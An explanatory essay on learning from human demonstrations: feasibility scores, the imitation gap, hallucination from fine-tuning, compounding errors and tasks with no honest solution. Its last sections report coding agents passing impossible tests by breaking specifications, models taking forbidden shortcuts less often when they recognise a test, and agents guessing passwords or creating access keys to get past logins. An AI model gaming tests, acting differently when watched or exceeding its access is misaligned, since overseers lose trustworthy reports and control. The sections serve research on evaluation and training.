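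For the shelf experiment, Cao and colleagues collected 43 demonstrations from the seven-joint arm and only five from the three-joint one. They compared their method with ordinary imitation, a method that follows the demonstrated states more strictly, and the earlier feasibility filter. Across 100 trials on a real arm, their method succeeded more often than the other three, and the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.000001).

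The scoring rule for that experiment gave 5,000 points for placing the book and subtracted 10,000 for hitting anything and one for each step. The learned policy averaged 2,746 points, slightly more than the demonstrations' 2,531, but its standard deviation was 2,712, against 362 for the demonstrations. A spread that wide suggests that some runs still ended in a collision or a misplaced book, so even good filtering didn't make the policy as reliable as the human demonstrators.

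Tests with simulated bodies show how much infeasible demonstrations can hurt performance. In one test, a two-legged walker learned from walkers whose feet had different friction, and 1,000 of the 1,100 demonstrations came from walkers very unlike it. Ordinary imitation earned an average return of 261, the stricter imitation method earned 19, and imitation with feasibility scores earned 3,144. The stricter method did worst because it put the most weight on matching movements that the walker's body couldn't make. The advantage of feasibility scores was less clear for a simulated swimmer and cheetah, where the gain over the earlier filter could have been due to chance.

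In these simulations, the extra training took less than 1% of the practice steps that the final imitation needed. But the learner has to practise shadowing paths that may be infeasible for it, and on a physical robot that practice could cause the collisions that the score is meant to prevent.

The score is also relative, which is a more basic limitation for a developer who wants a witness. Because the formula subtracts D_min, the best demonstration gets a 1 even if the learner can't follow it. If the three totals were 8, 10 and 18, the scores would again be 1, 0.37 and 0.007, although none of the runs is feasible. The raw total is more informative, since a total of zero means the learner reproduced every state.

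However, a large total doesn't prove that the task is impossible, because the comparison is made moment by moment. A robot that could follow the same path at half speed would score badly. An unsafe run can also have a small total, since a path only two centimetres from the demonstrated one may hit a book.

*Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) surveys later methods. One alternative is to match how often the demonstrator visits each state and ignore the order of the visits. This tolerates different dynamics, but the learner can match the demonstrator's visits without reproducing the behaviour that matters. For example, if the expert drives clockwise round a circle, a learner that drives anticlockwise visits every state as often as the expert does and so matches perfectly, even though driving the wrong way round a one-way roundabout would be dangerous.

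Gangwani and colleagues (2022) train an intermediate policy in the learner's own environment to match the expert's movements as closely as it can. The learner then imitates this surrogate instead of the expert. The learner can do everything the surrogate does because both have the same body. If the surrogate also completes the task safely, its run shows that the learner can too, which the original demonstration did not show. Demonstrations collected from many different machines contain several incompatible ways of moving, so Qiu and colleagues grouped similar runs and picked out the relevant ones. For bodies that differ more, such as a legged robot and a wheeled one, researchers train a model to translate the expert's states into the learner's.

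Of the 29 algorithms that Burnwal and colleagues compare in their survey, only three can handle an expert and a learner with different dynamics. They list safe imitation as an open problem and note that most studies judge a learner by its total reward, which it can earn by behaving quite differently from the expert.

Burnwal and colleagues also point out that two robots of the same make can differ. A worn part, a low battery, a slippery floor or a heavier load changes the robot's dynamics. A witness for a new robot with a full battery may no longer hold for the same robot at the end of the day, so a developer should repeat the replay under the most extreme conditions the robot will face.

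### When the human is more limited than the machine

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't help when a demonstration is feasible for the learner but far from the best it could do, which happens especially when the demonstrator is more restricted than the learner. People who teach robots are often in this position. A person steering a robot arm with a joystick may be able to move it along only one axis at a time, so she moves it across, stops, switches mode, moves it down, stops again and closes the gripper. The arm could do all of this in one smooth movement.

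In *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) assume that the expert is competent and reaches the right goal, but can use only some of the actions available to the robot. The demonstrations are still direct evidence of what the robot can do, because it can perform every action the expert did. But imitation would also copy the expert's pauses and detours, so their method learns from the demonstrations how close each state is to the goal and ignores which actions the expert took.

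A neural network learns to assign each demonstrated state a value of δᵏ, where k is the number of steps left to the goal and δ is slightly below 1. If δ is 0.95, the goal has a value of 1, a state 10 steps away has 0.60 and a state 40 steps away has 0.13. The robot then practises by reinforcement learning, and its reward for each step is the rise in this value.

An earlier version of the idea gave a value near zero to any state that the robot visited and the expert didn't. That discouraged shortcuts, since a shortcut consists of such states. Li and colleagues instead fill in the missing values from the robot's own runs:

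1. They query the network several times with random parts of it switched off. If the answers agree about a state at least as well as they do for the expert's least certain state, the method counts that state as reliable.
2. When a stretch of the robot's run begins and ends in reliable states, the states in between get values that rise smoothly from one end to the other.
3. Early in training, the method replaces most of these estimates with zero, and it trusts them more as training goes on.

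Suppose the robot leaves a reliable state 40 steps from the goal and six steps later reaches another that is ten steps from the goal. The state halfway between them counts as 25 steps away and gets a value of 0.28. The robot earns reward along the whole shortcut, although no human took it. The gradual start was necessary in one simulated task, where the robot became overconfident and never learned to complete the task when Li and colleagues trusted the estimates from the beginning.

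In a simple grid world, the new method learned from a single demonstration, in which the expert could move in four directions and took 32 steps. The learner could also move diagonally and averaged 25.2 steps, while the shortest possible route was 24. None of the other methods beat the expert. In a maze, experts with limited acceleration took 264 steps on average. The new method took about 100 and always reached the goal, while copying the experts' actions directly succeeded 12% of the time.

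Li and colleagues also tested a real robot arm that had to pick up a cube, after training in simulation on 550 demonstrations recorded with a game controller. A policy that copied the demonstrations took 100 seconds and the new one took 12, which is about eight times faster, though they report ten. The test was fairly easy because the gripper always pointed down and the cube was in one of three fixed positions. The method also needs a clear goal state, so it doesn't suit tasks with no end point, such as keeping a server running.

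In the maze, every action the successful learner took was outside the range the experts could use. The demonstrations showed that the goal could be reached, but not what happens at such accelerations. Li and colleagues restricted the experts' actions to mimic a realistic situation in which operators limit a fast robot for safety while people teach it. If the limit was there to protect somebody, a learner that exceeds it removes that protection. The reward measures progress towards the goal, with no penalty for speed or force, and Li and colleagues report success and time but no measure of harm.

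Before removing the human's limits, a developer should sort them into inconveniences and constraints. For example, a joystick that moves one axis at a time is an inconvenience that can be removed without loss, but a speed limit near people is a constraint that belongs in the robot's task. The recording alone may not show which limits are which, and inferring constraints from what experts avoid is itself difficult.

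Human success is evidence that an agent can complete a task if the agent can do everything the human could. If the agent can also do things the human couldn't, human failure is only weak evidence that the agent can't complete the task. For example, such an agent might be able to replace a disk without an outage even if no technician ever has.

### The careful human driver

Regulators of automated driving compare vehicles with a hypothetical human driver rather than a recorded one. UN Regulation No. 157, which has applied to automated lane-keeping systems since 2021, treats a risk as unreasonable if it exceeds that of a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

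A broader UN rule followed on 24 June 2026. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) describes it as the first global regulation for fully autonomous driving, with support from the European Union, China, Japan, Britain, Canada and the United States. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists it as UN Regulation No. 185. UN News expected it to enter into force within about a month, but *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (The Straits Times, 2026) gives January 2027. The later date fits the treaty procedure, which gives governments six months to object after the UN formally notifies them, as it did on 30 July (United Nations, 2026).

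The new rule keeps the human comparison. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but the rule prescribes no fixed tests. *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths, describes a separate requirement that the system not create unreasonable risk to its occupants or other road users.

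The argument here is that a careful driver could have avoided a certain collision, so a safe response existed and the machine should have found one too. In the disk repair, a recording proves that someone did the job, but this driver is imaginary, so whether she could have avoided the collision depends on what the regulator or manufacturer assumes about her.

Regulation 157's guidance on critical traffic situations models an attentive driver who takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. At 60 km/h the car covers about 19 metres in that time, then needs roughly 23 more to stop under hard braking, so this driver will hit a stationary obstacle that appears 35 metres ahead. A machine with the same brakes that starts braking after 0.3 seconds will stop after about 28 metres. If a regulator counted only the collisions that the model driver could have prevented,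 it would excuse the machine for a crash it could have avoided. The same problem arises with vision, because a car can have sensors on every side while a driver looks in one direction at a time.

The phrase "at least" allows a regulator to ask for more than human performance but doesn't specify how much more. The drafts of the official guidance leave much to manufacturers. A British proposal from May 2026, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the standard, and it allows approaches based on either a reference driver or behaviour. Another draft on GlobalAutoRegs calls the human driver a "technology-neutral comparator" and doesn't presume that any one approach is better. Two manufacturers could therefore both claim to match a careful driver and mean different things. A comparison of average safety could also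 hide a weakness, because a system that prevents many rear-end collisions might still be worse than a person at junctions.

Comparing a self-driving vehicle with a human driver sets too low a standard in some situations and assumes abilities the vehicle lacks in others. A driver can often guess from a child's posture that he is about to run. She can also get out to drag a branch off the road, or to look under the car if she feels a bump and doesn't know what she has hit. A vehicle with nobody aboard can't do these things. In such situations, the fact that a careful driver would respond safely isn't evidence that the vehicle can. The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle has a safe response of its own, such as staying where it is until a person arrives.

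## Checking that the agent knows what the human knew and can copy it accurately

An agent can have every permission the technician had and still fail because it lacks something she knew. Suppose the shop has two standby machines, and each week one of them is a day behind. A colleague tells the technician which one it is, and she sends the orders to the other. The recordings include her commands but not that conversation. Over a hundred repairs she picks each machine about half the time, and nothing in the agent's inputs explains the choice, so an agent that imitates her learns to choose at random.

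The agent should compare the two machines before it redirects anything. The technician never did this because she never needed to, so no recording shows it. Her runs prove only that the repair is possible for someone who already knows which machine is current.

### Poisoned Doors

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) reduces this problem to a choice between doors, with four in the version tested. The first door has a lock with a fixed code. Entering the right code earns a reward of 1, and a wrong code earns nothing. The other three doors are unlocked. In each round, one of them, chosen at random, gives a reward of 2, and the other two each give a penalty of 2. The expert knows which door is good, so it opens that door immediately and earns 2 every time.

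The learner doesn't know. Imitation training adjusts its probabilities to make the expert's choices as likely as possible, and Weihs and colleagues prove that the best it can do is to average the expert's behaviour over all the states that look the same to the learner:

π_learner(a | o) = E[ π_expert(a | s), given that state s looks like o ]

Here the average gives each unlocked door a probability of one third. The learner's expected reward is therefore

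(1/3)(2) + (2/3)(−2) = −2/3

With N doors, the learner's average reward is −2(N − 3)/(N − 1), which approaches −2 as the number of doors grows. The locked door would have given a reward of 1 every time. It is the best choice for anyone who can't tell the other doors apart, but the expert never touches it, so the demonstrations don't reveal the code or suggest that the door is worth opening. More demonstrations don't help, because they only bring the learner closer to the same average.

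Sometimes the gap only slows the agent down. For example, an agent might start in the middle of a corridor that runs 20 squares each way, with a reward at one end, and see only one square ahead. An expert who sees the whole corridor walks straight to the reward. An agent that copies the expert averages "always left" and "always right" into a coin toss at every step, and needs about 380 steps on average to reach the reward. It would need about 39 if it walked to one end and turned back if nothing was there.

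Weihs and colleagues trained learners on a two-dimensional version of this task, with teachers who could see different distances. A learner did nearly as well as its range of view allowed when the teacher saw exactly as far as it did, and much worse when the teacher saw even slightly further. This suggests that anyone who hasn't recorded the demonstrations yet can take an easy precaution by having the human work from the agent's inputs. A technician who skipped the lunch and works at a console that shows only what the agent will receive would have to compare the two standby machines herself, and the recording would show her doing it.

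### Learning what the expert never showed

If the recordings already exist, the missing behaviour has to come from somewhere else. ADVISOR, the method that Weihs and colleagues propose, gets it from a reward. It trains a second, auxiliary model purely to predict the expert's action from the learner's inputs. Where that model predicts well, the expert's choice depends on things the learner can observe, and the learner should imitate. Where it predicts badly, the learner should go by the reward. The training loss in each state is

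w · (imitation loss) + (1 − w) · (reward-learning loss), with w = exp( −α D )

where D is the KL divergence between the expert's choice and the auxiliary model's prediction, and α sets how quickly imitation gives way. At the three unlocked doors the auxiliary model gives the expert's choice a probability of one third, so D is ln 3, or about 1.1 nats. With α at 4, say, the weight on imitation is about 0.01. Once the learner is standing at the lock, the right digits are the same every time, the auxiliary model can learn them, and the weight rises towards 1.

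On Poisoned Doors, ADVISOR earned the full reward of 1. Pure imitation earned −0.59, close to the predicted −2/3. Pure reinforcement learning earned 0 because it never found the code, which is one of 59,049 possibilities. Methods that combined imitation and reward learning in fixed proportions or one after the other also lost reward on average.

A second test is closer to a safety problem. The agent has to cross a grid with rivers of lava in the dark, and one of its actions turns on the light. The expert knows the map, so it walks the shortest path even in the dark and never turns on the light. In the variant where the light stays on once it is turned on, ADVISOR scored 0.8 out of 1 and every other type of method scored 0. The benefit was smaller in realistic simulated homes. ADVISOR reached a given point 88.2% of the time, compared with 79.0% for the next best method. When the task was to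 find a given type of object, pure reinforcement learning did slightly better than ADVISOR, at 31.6% against 29.9%.

ADVISOR needs a reward signal, a place to explore where mistakes do little harm and, in its main form, a teacher who can say what to do in any state the learner reaches. The learner could hardly have guessed the code, so the teacher presumably supplied it after the learner had walked up to a door that the teacher would never choose. A set of recordings can't provide guidance for states the human never reached. The reward also matters most where the human example is least useful. If the employer's reward is still based on row counts in a few old tables, that reward would determine the choice of standby machine under ADVISOR.

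The method in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) needs no reward signal. In the paper's main example, one of two doors hides gold worth 10 and the other hides a tiger, which carries a penalty of 100. The agent can listen at the doors first, for a penalty of 1. The expert knows where the tiger is, so it never listens. Ignoring discounting, an imitator that picks a door at random averages −45, while an agent that listens once and always hears correctly gets 9. If the agent hears correctly only 85% of the time, it has to listen more than once, because opening a door after a single listen still averages −7.5.

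The method has three stages:

1. Infer from the demonstrations what the expert was trying to achieve, allowing for the hidden facts that the expert knew.
2. Add a prior, a stated belief about how costly it is to explore in certain states. The developer sets the reward there to a fraction k of the highest reward available.
3. In a simulator, train a policy that keeps track of its own uncertainty and chooses the best action given what it has observed so far.

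The value of k controls the agent's caution. When k is near 1, the agent listens until it is almost certain, and at exactly 1 it never stops listening. When k is very low, it opens a door on little or no evidence. In a larger maze, a middle range of values produced about the same behaviour as a reward Vuorio and colleagues wrote by hand, while the version without the prior began by picking a door at random.

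Here the developer supplies what the demonstrations leave out. Vuorio and colleagues assume a known list of states where exploring is allowed, a simulator in which the hidden facts vary as they will in use, and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. They also set the lowest possible reward, −100, by hand. They say the problem can't be solved without prior information about how much harm exploring can do, because expert data doesn't show which states are safe to explore. For the disk repair, somebody would have to tell the agent that reading both machines' logs is harmless and that redirecting orders as an experiment is not.

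### Human answers that contain more than the model knows

The same gap arises when developers fine-tune a language model, which means training it further on example answers after its main training. A person who knows where an obscure poet was born writes down the town. A model that never learned this fact can't copy the person's knowledge, but it can learn to answer questions about birthplaces confidently. The safe answer for the model would be "I don't know", which the examples don't show because the expert never needed it.

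In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman and colleagues varied the share of fine-tuning examples that contained facts the model didn't know. The model learned those examples more slowly than the others, and its tendency to state falsehoods rose linearly as it learned them. Kang and colleagues (2024), as summarised in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), found that when a fine-tuned model is asked a question beyond its knowledge, it imitates the responses given in training for examples it didn't know.

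Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, studied an ordinary training set of 3,468 prompts with answers written by volunteers. For each factual claim in an answer, they had another model write five questions, then sampled two replies to each question from the untrained base model, Qwen 3 4B. A claim counted as known if at least two of the questions got a correct reply and no more than two got a contradictory one. About a fifth of the claims failed this test. They then trained the model on three versions of the data with different shares of known claims and had it write biographies of 500 people.

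| Known share of the factual claims in training | Biographies refused | Share of claims supported in the rest | Supported claims in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 3,680 |

All three versions contained the same 302 examples of refusing to answer, but the model benefited substantially from them only when the remaining answers stayed within its knowledge. The other two versions plausibly taught it to refuse some questions it couldn't answer and answer others anyway, with nothing to distinguish the two kinds. The harm also didn't grow linearly, since it had reached its full extent by the halfway point, though this result comes from one small model and one dataset.

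When trained only on known claims, the model was more accurate but produced far fewer true statements. Part of the higher accuracy comes from declining to write about people it would have described incorrectly. In the main experiment, the model trained on the filtered data also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test. Most of the refused prompts asked for creative writing.

Some of these errors may instead occur because training on unknown facts makes a model less accurate on facts it already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on equal numbers of known and unknown facts, then tested them on other facts they had known beforehand. Accuracy on these fell by about 15 points from its peak, but held steady when the training data contained no unknown facts.

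Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the models were merely copying the habit of always answering, in which case the content of the new facts shouldn't matter. They invented places and assigned them to countries, giving some places names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. A million facts about the places with realistic names cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, compared with at most 4 for the places with codes. The main cause seems to be interference, where storing a fact about Bergadena disturbs what the model has stored about similar names, such as Milan. Adding a penalty for drifting from an earlier snapshot of the model reduced the 15-point loss to about 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

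These results contradict Becker and colleagues less than they seem to. Kaplan and colleagues count only mistakes about things the model used to know, whereas many of the 500 biographies concern people it never knew much about. Interference explains how training damages old knowledge, but not why a model with no knowledge to damage would bluff. The refusal counts in the table suggest that copying is part of the reason.

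An agent that bluffs can do more harm than a model that makes up someone's birthplace. Suppose the technician's written reports all include the line "snapshot verified" because she always verified the snapshot. A model trained only on the reports can learn to write that line without learning to do the check.

### How small copying errors grow

Even if the agent has all the information it needs and copies the technician almost perfectly, its rare mistakes can do far more harm than you would expect from their number, because each mistake changes the situation the agent faces next. After a mistyped command, the server is in a state that no recording contains, so the agent has no example of what to do.

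Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. The reasoning takes a few lines. Let the task have H steps, let the learner choose wrongly with probability ε in the states the expert visits, and charge at most 1 for each step spent off course. The first mistake falls on step t with probability at most ε. In the worst case the learner never recovers, so it pays for that step and all the later ones, H − t + 1 in total. Adding up over all steps gives

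extra cost ≤ Σₜ ε (H − t + 1) = ε H(H + 1)/2

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, an agent can spend about 5 steps off course in a 100-step task and about 20 in a 200-step task. If each mistake affected only the step where it happened, the totals would be 0.1 and 0.2.

The worst case, in which the extra loss grows with the square of the number of steps H, assumes that the learner never recovers from a mistake and that the loss keeps accumulating. If the learner always recovers within five steps, the extra loss is at most 5εH, where ε is the error rate per step, so it grows only in proportion to the task's length. If a single mistake would break a rule, such as losing no orders, the chance of breaking it is at most εH. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, that chance is still close to 10% over 100 steps.

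Ross and Bagnell proposed letting the expert act at first and handing over control gradually, so that the learner trains on states that its own behaviour produces. They tested this on two video games, with a human as the expert in one and a planning program in the other. Like ADVISOR, the method requires an expert to be present during training.

More recent theory separates tasks where actions come from a finite list, such as typed commands, from tasks where actions are continuous, such as moving a robot's joint. With a finite list, the growth in error may disappear altogether if training uses the standard loss for predicting text. This is the result of *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), as described in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025). It depends on the learner matching the expert's choices exactly most of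 the time. A robot that should turn a joint by 0.4137 radians will turn it by 0.4136 or 0.4139 and never match exactly.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, for such continuous actions, the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If each step enlarges a deviation by 10%, a hundredth of a millimetre becomes 14 centimetres after 100 steps. Surprisingly, this can happen even in systems that are stable by themselves, where a disturbance dies away if nobody interferes. The proof uses two such systems, each with its own expert, and data too sparse to show which one the learner is in. Each expert's policy keeps its own system steady but would destabilise the other, so a learner that imitates the experts faithfully will destabilise one of the two. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but the experts didn't demonstrate that. In the paper's simulation, sending no commands, or random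 ones, gave larger errors at first but smaller errors by the end than all the policies learned from the expert.

The theorem covers learners that train only on recordings and whose actions vary smoothly with the current state, with at most some fixed random noise. Simchowitz and colleagues found that two techniques already popular in robotics help. Committing to several actions at a time gives a stable system time to settle between decisions. Diffusion policies also help, by drawing each action from a learned distribution that can take complicated shapes. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from an expert's ordinary runs can always avoid exponentially growing errors.

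Simple imitation can also work, even in systems that aren't stable by themselves, if the expert's runs are spread widely enough around the usual path and the expert steers back to it from wherever each run starts. A flawless recording is therefore poor material for training an agent, although it is good evidence that the task is possible. For training, the employer would do better to have the technician start some practice repairs with a half-finished snapshot or a mistyped command, and record how she recovers.

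### When the closest copy is a failure

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that "copy the human as closely as possible" can be the wrong goal for an agent that can't copy exactly. Suppose a person stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot takes ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock the pile over in a way that looks almost exactly like the human's accident, so trying to copy the human as closely as possible could lead it to knock the pile over.

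The robot that fails every time is the closest to the human by KL divergence. It always does something the human does in 5% of trials, so its divergence from the human is ln(1/0.05), or about 3 nats. The human never stacks blocks in ten seconds, so a robot that does so even occasionally has an infinite divergence, and an observer could tell it apart at once. The demonstrations contain no examples of the slow success that everybody wants.

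Christiano writes that imitation is appealing because a copycat "never does anything you wouldn't do". The failing robot meets this standard, since people sometimes knock over blocks. The standard is weak because it allows an agent to do all the time what a person does rarely and by accident.

A nearly accurate copy of a safe demonstration can also be unsafe, even when the agent could have done the task safely another way. A robot that copies a jump across a ditch at 95% of the right speed lands in the ditch, although it could have walked across the bridge. If the technician switches the orders over in a two-second lull and the agent needs three seconds, a close copy of her repair may lose an order. Closing the shop for ten minutes would be clumsier and look nothing like her run, but it would lose no orders.

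Christiano first discusses several objections to mimicry that he thinks matter less than this one. If the human is bad at the task, the AI can imitate a human who has help from another AI. If the human has information that the AI lacks, the AI can predict what the human would do given the AI's own sensor readings. The second reply looks too optimistic given Poisoned Doors, where the best prediction the learner can make from its own inputs is a one-in-three guess, and acting on it earns −2/3.

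For the block-stacking problem, Christiano suggests falling back on maximisation. The robot could infer the human's goal and pursue it, or it could try to earn a high score from a person who rates how well it carries out the intended behaviour. Either approach would favour the slow stack over the collapse. But both bring back the risk that the agent will raise a score in ways nobody intended. That risk was a reason to prefer imitation, and Christiano says he would like to avoid some of those problems.

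His follow-up, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, proposes that the human adapt as well. A person, Hugh, must always complete the task, but he tries to make his work look like that of Arthur, the AI, while Arthur tries to imitate Hugh. A second AI, Eva, guesses which of them produced each result. Hugh would learn to stack blocks slowly, because Eva can recognise a fast stack as his. Arthur could no longer pass for Hugh by failing the task, because Hugh never fails and Eva can tell success from failure.

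If this works, Arthur learns the "intersection" of Hugh's abilities and his own, meaning whatever both can do in a way that Eva can't tell apart. The intersection can be small. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, it contains no way of moving. The scheme also takes a lot of human work, and Hugh has to understand Eva's judgments well enough to adjust to them. Its safety advantage is that Arthur never optimises for results in the world, so Hugh still does all the planning. Hugh's adapted run is also better evidence than his natural one, because he has deliberately chosen a method that Arthur can follow.

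### Starting the agent partway through

A developer can check for missing knowledge and for copying errors with one test: can the agent, using only its own inputs, complete the demonstrated task when it starts from points along the demonstration? For the disk repair it goes like this:

1. Restore a copy of the server to several moments in the technician's run, including the first alarm.
2. Give the agent only the inputs it will have in use, and vary whatever the technician knew privately. The out-of-date standby machine should sometimes be A and sometimes B.
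3. Let the agent finish the repair many times from each point, and apply both the verifier and the separate safety check.

The pattern of failures helps to identify the cause. Say the repair takes 40 commands. If the agent finishes safely in 98% of trials with 10 commands left, 96% with 20 left and 92% with all 40 left, it is probably making a slip in about one command in 500. If its success rate is 96% with 20 commands left but 48% with 21, the 21st command from the end probably depends on something the agent doesn't know.

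As an easier first check, a developer can follow ADVISOR and train an auxiliary model to predict the technician's commands from the agent's inputs, then note where its predictions are uncertain. Some of this uncertainty will be harmless, because the technician may have chosen at random between two equally good commands. For a model that will learn from written answers, the questions that Becker and colleagues asked the base model provide a similar check before training.

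Starting every trial on the technician's own path makes the test too easy, because the agent will sooner or later leave that path. Some trials should therefore start slightly off it, for example just after a mistyped command. Late starts also make the test easier, because the technician has already made the difficult choices by then. Trials that begin at the first alarm provide the strongest evidence. If the agent finishes those safely, it has itself shown that the task can be completed safely, even if its route was nothing like hers.

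## When no human solution is available

Some tasks have no demonstration to check. Suppose the shop's owner wants a failing disk replaced without a single second in which customers can't order, and nobody has a recording of such a repair. There are three possible reasons:

- The task is impossible as specified. For example, the rules forbid both redirecting orders and pausing the shop, and the server can't run with the disk out. The owner has to change the rules.
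- The task is possible, but nobody has recorded a solution. Perhaps a night-shift technician does it every month, and the owner only has to ask her.
- The task is possible only for a system that surpasses people, because it means changing settings on 200 machines within a tenth of a second. The owner can let agents try it on a simulated server, with a strict verifier.

These three kinds of task look the same from outside, because in each case there is no recording of a human solution and agents keep failing. The 21 Terminal-Bench 3 tasks whose solvability the auditors labelled "uncertified" could be of any of these kinds.

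### Coding tasks with no honest solution

To study what agents do with impossible tasks, researchers need tasks known to be impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) creates them by altering the tests of ordinary coding tasks to contradict the written specification. Each task has two versions. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires a wrong answer. For example, if a function should return 4 for an input of 2, the test requires 5. In the "conflicting" version, the correct test stays and a second test requires 5 for the same input. No program that follows the specification can pass all the tests in either version.

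A language model wrote the alterations, and some of them didn't work. Zhong and colleagues therefore ran the altered SWE-bench tests against the original human fix and against an empty change, and dropped any alteration that let either one pass. The human fix follows the specification, so if it fails the altered tests, that is evidence that they contradict the specification. The check removed 8.8% of the one-off alterations and 3.4% of the conflicting ones, leaving 349 tasks. Zhong and colleagues could not run it on their other 103 tasks, which are programming-contest problems that came without standard solutions.

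The instructions told the agents to follow the specification, to stop and explain if a test contradicted it, and not to modify the tests. The agents could read and edit the tests, and could submit up to ten times. These are the shares of SWE-bench tasks that three of the models passed anyway:

| Model | One-off version | Conflicting version | Conflicting version, with a way to stop and report |
|---|---|---|---|
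| GPT-5 | 76% | 54% | 9% |
| o3 | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 50% | a much smaller drop |

On the contest problems, which involve a single file, GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions.

The last column shows the results when Zhong and colleagues let agents submit a phrase that flagged an error in the task for a human and ended the attempt at once. Without this option, an agent that failed the tests got feedback and had to carry on. The instructions had already told the agents to stop, so for the two OpenAI models much of the problem seems to have been that stopping didn't end the attempt. The option slightly reduced success on the original, solvable tasks.

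The wording of the instructions also mattered. On the conflicting contest problems, GPT-5 passed 92% under a loose instruction and 1% under the strict one, though the wording made no significant difference on the solvable originals. On the SWE-bench tasks, the strict instruction lowered the pass rate only from 66% to 54%. Hiding the tests cut the rate almost to zero but also made agents worse at the solvable tasks. Difficulty doesn't explain the violations, because agents were more likely to pass the impossible version of a task if the original was easy.

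Usman (2026), in *Under Pressure*, found that a very small model was similarly sensitive to wording on mathematically impossible tasks, such as adding up a list of any length in constant time. After a calm follow-up message, 7 of 20 replies acknowledged the impossibility and none showed signs of a shortcut. After a message that called a narrow shortcut acceptable, none acknowledged the impossibility and 11 showed signs of a shortcut. Usman scored the replies by keywords, and the calm message said that the constraint couldn't be met, so the experiment is weak evidence of what the model would admit unprompted.

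### Rates for 2026 models

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally had higher rates. The UK government's AI Security Institute reported no clear trend with capability in its own evaluation, and concluded that a developer's training methods matter a great deal.

Developers now run similar tests before a release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, as summarised online in *Reward Hacking*, compares it with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. On impossible coding problems, Mythos Preview took a forbidden shortcut in 37.5% of cases, or 20.0% when the prompt warned against it. The rates for Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, the rate for Mythos Preview was 13.3% without the warning and 3.8% with it. The rate for Opus 4.6 was higher with the warning (31.6%) than without it (24.0%), so a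 warning doesn't always help. Anthropic's problems differ from those in ImpossibleBench, so the two sets of rates are not comparable.

Such rates may also be too low. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports tests on tasks that offered a tempting shortcut but were not necessarily impossible. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But in one environment, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is real, a test that a model recognises as a test will underestimate how often the model breaks rules in actual use.

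### What an impossible task teaches

A task that can't be passed without breaking the rules distorts the score in an evaluation. It does more harm in training, because every reward for passing it reinforces rule-breaking.

A common way to train coding models is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts each task several times, and the method scores each attempt by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose seven of eight attempts at an impossible task are honest and receive a reward of 0, while one passes by violating the specification and receives 1. The violation scores about +2.6 and each honest attempt about −0.4. Training then makes the violation more likely and the honest attempts less likely, including any that stopped to report the conflict.

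Partial credit doesn't help. If the honest attempts pass 19 of 20 tests and get a reward of 0.95, the scores are the same as before, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap in rewards. If all eight attempts are honest and get the same reward, the task provides no training signal.

Anthropic found tasks with no available human solution in its own training. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (one model with different safeguards), a small fraction of the computer-use tasks opened on a login page but supplied no password. The rewards therefore favoured guessing passwords and, in extreme cases, creating new access keys. Anthropic then tested its models on login pages in environments that had not shown this fault in training. Every Claude model tried to get past the login in every run, and Mythos 5.1 overstepped more seriously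 in about 20% of runs.

Anthropic concludes that the behaviour generalised from the faulty tasks. The test is better evidence of how common the behaviour is than of its cause, because every model showed it at a rate of 100%, which leaves no unaffected model for comparison.

A wider audit found that around half of the computer-use environments either rewarded such behaviour or made it possible, and Anthropic temporarily removed them from future training runs. Earlier checks had missed the problem partly because they used older models, which couldn't find some of the shortcuts. As the arithmetic above suggests, a model too weak to break the rules gets no reward from an impossible task and learns nothing from it, so the task can do no harm until a stronger model trains on it. Developers therefore need to repeat the check for each new model.

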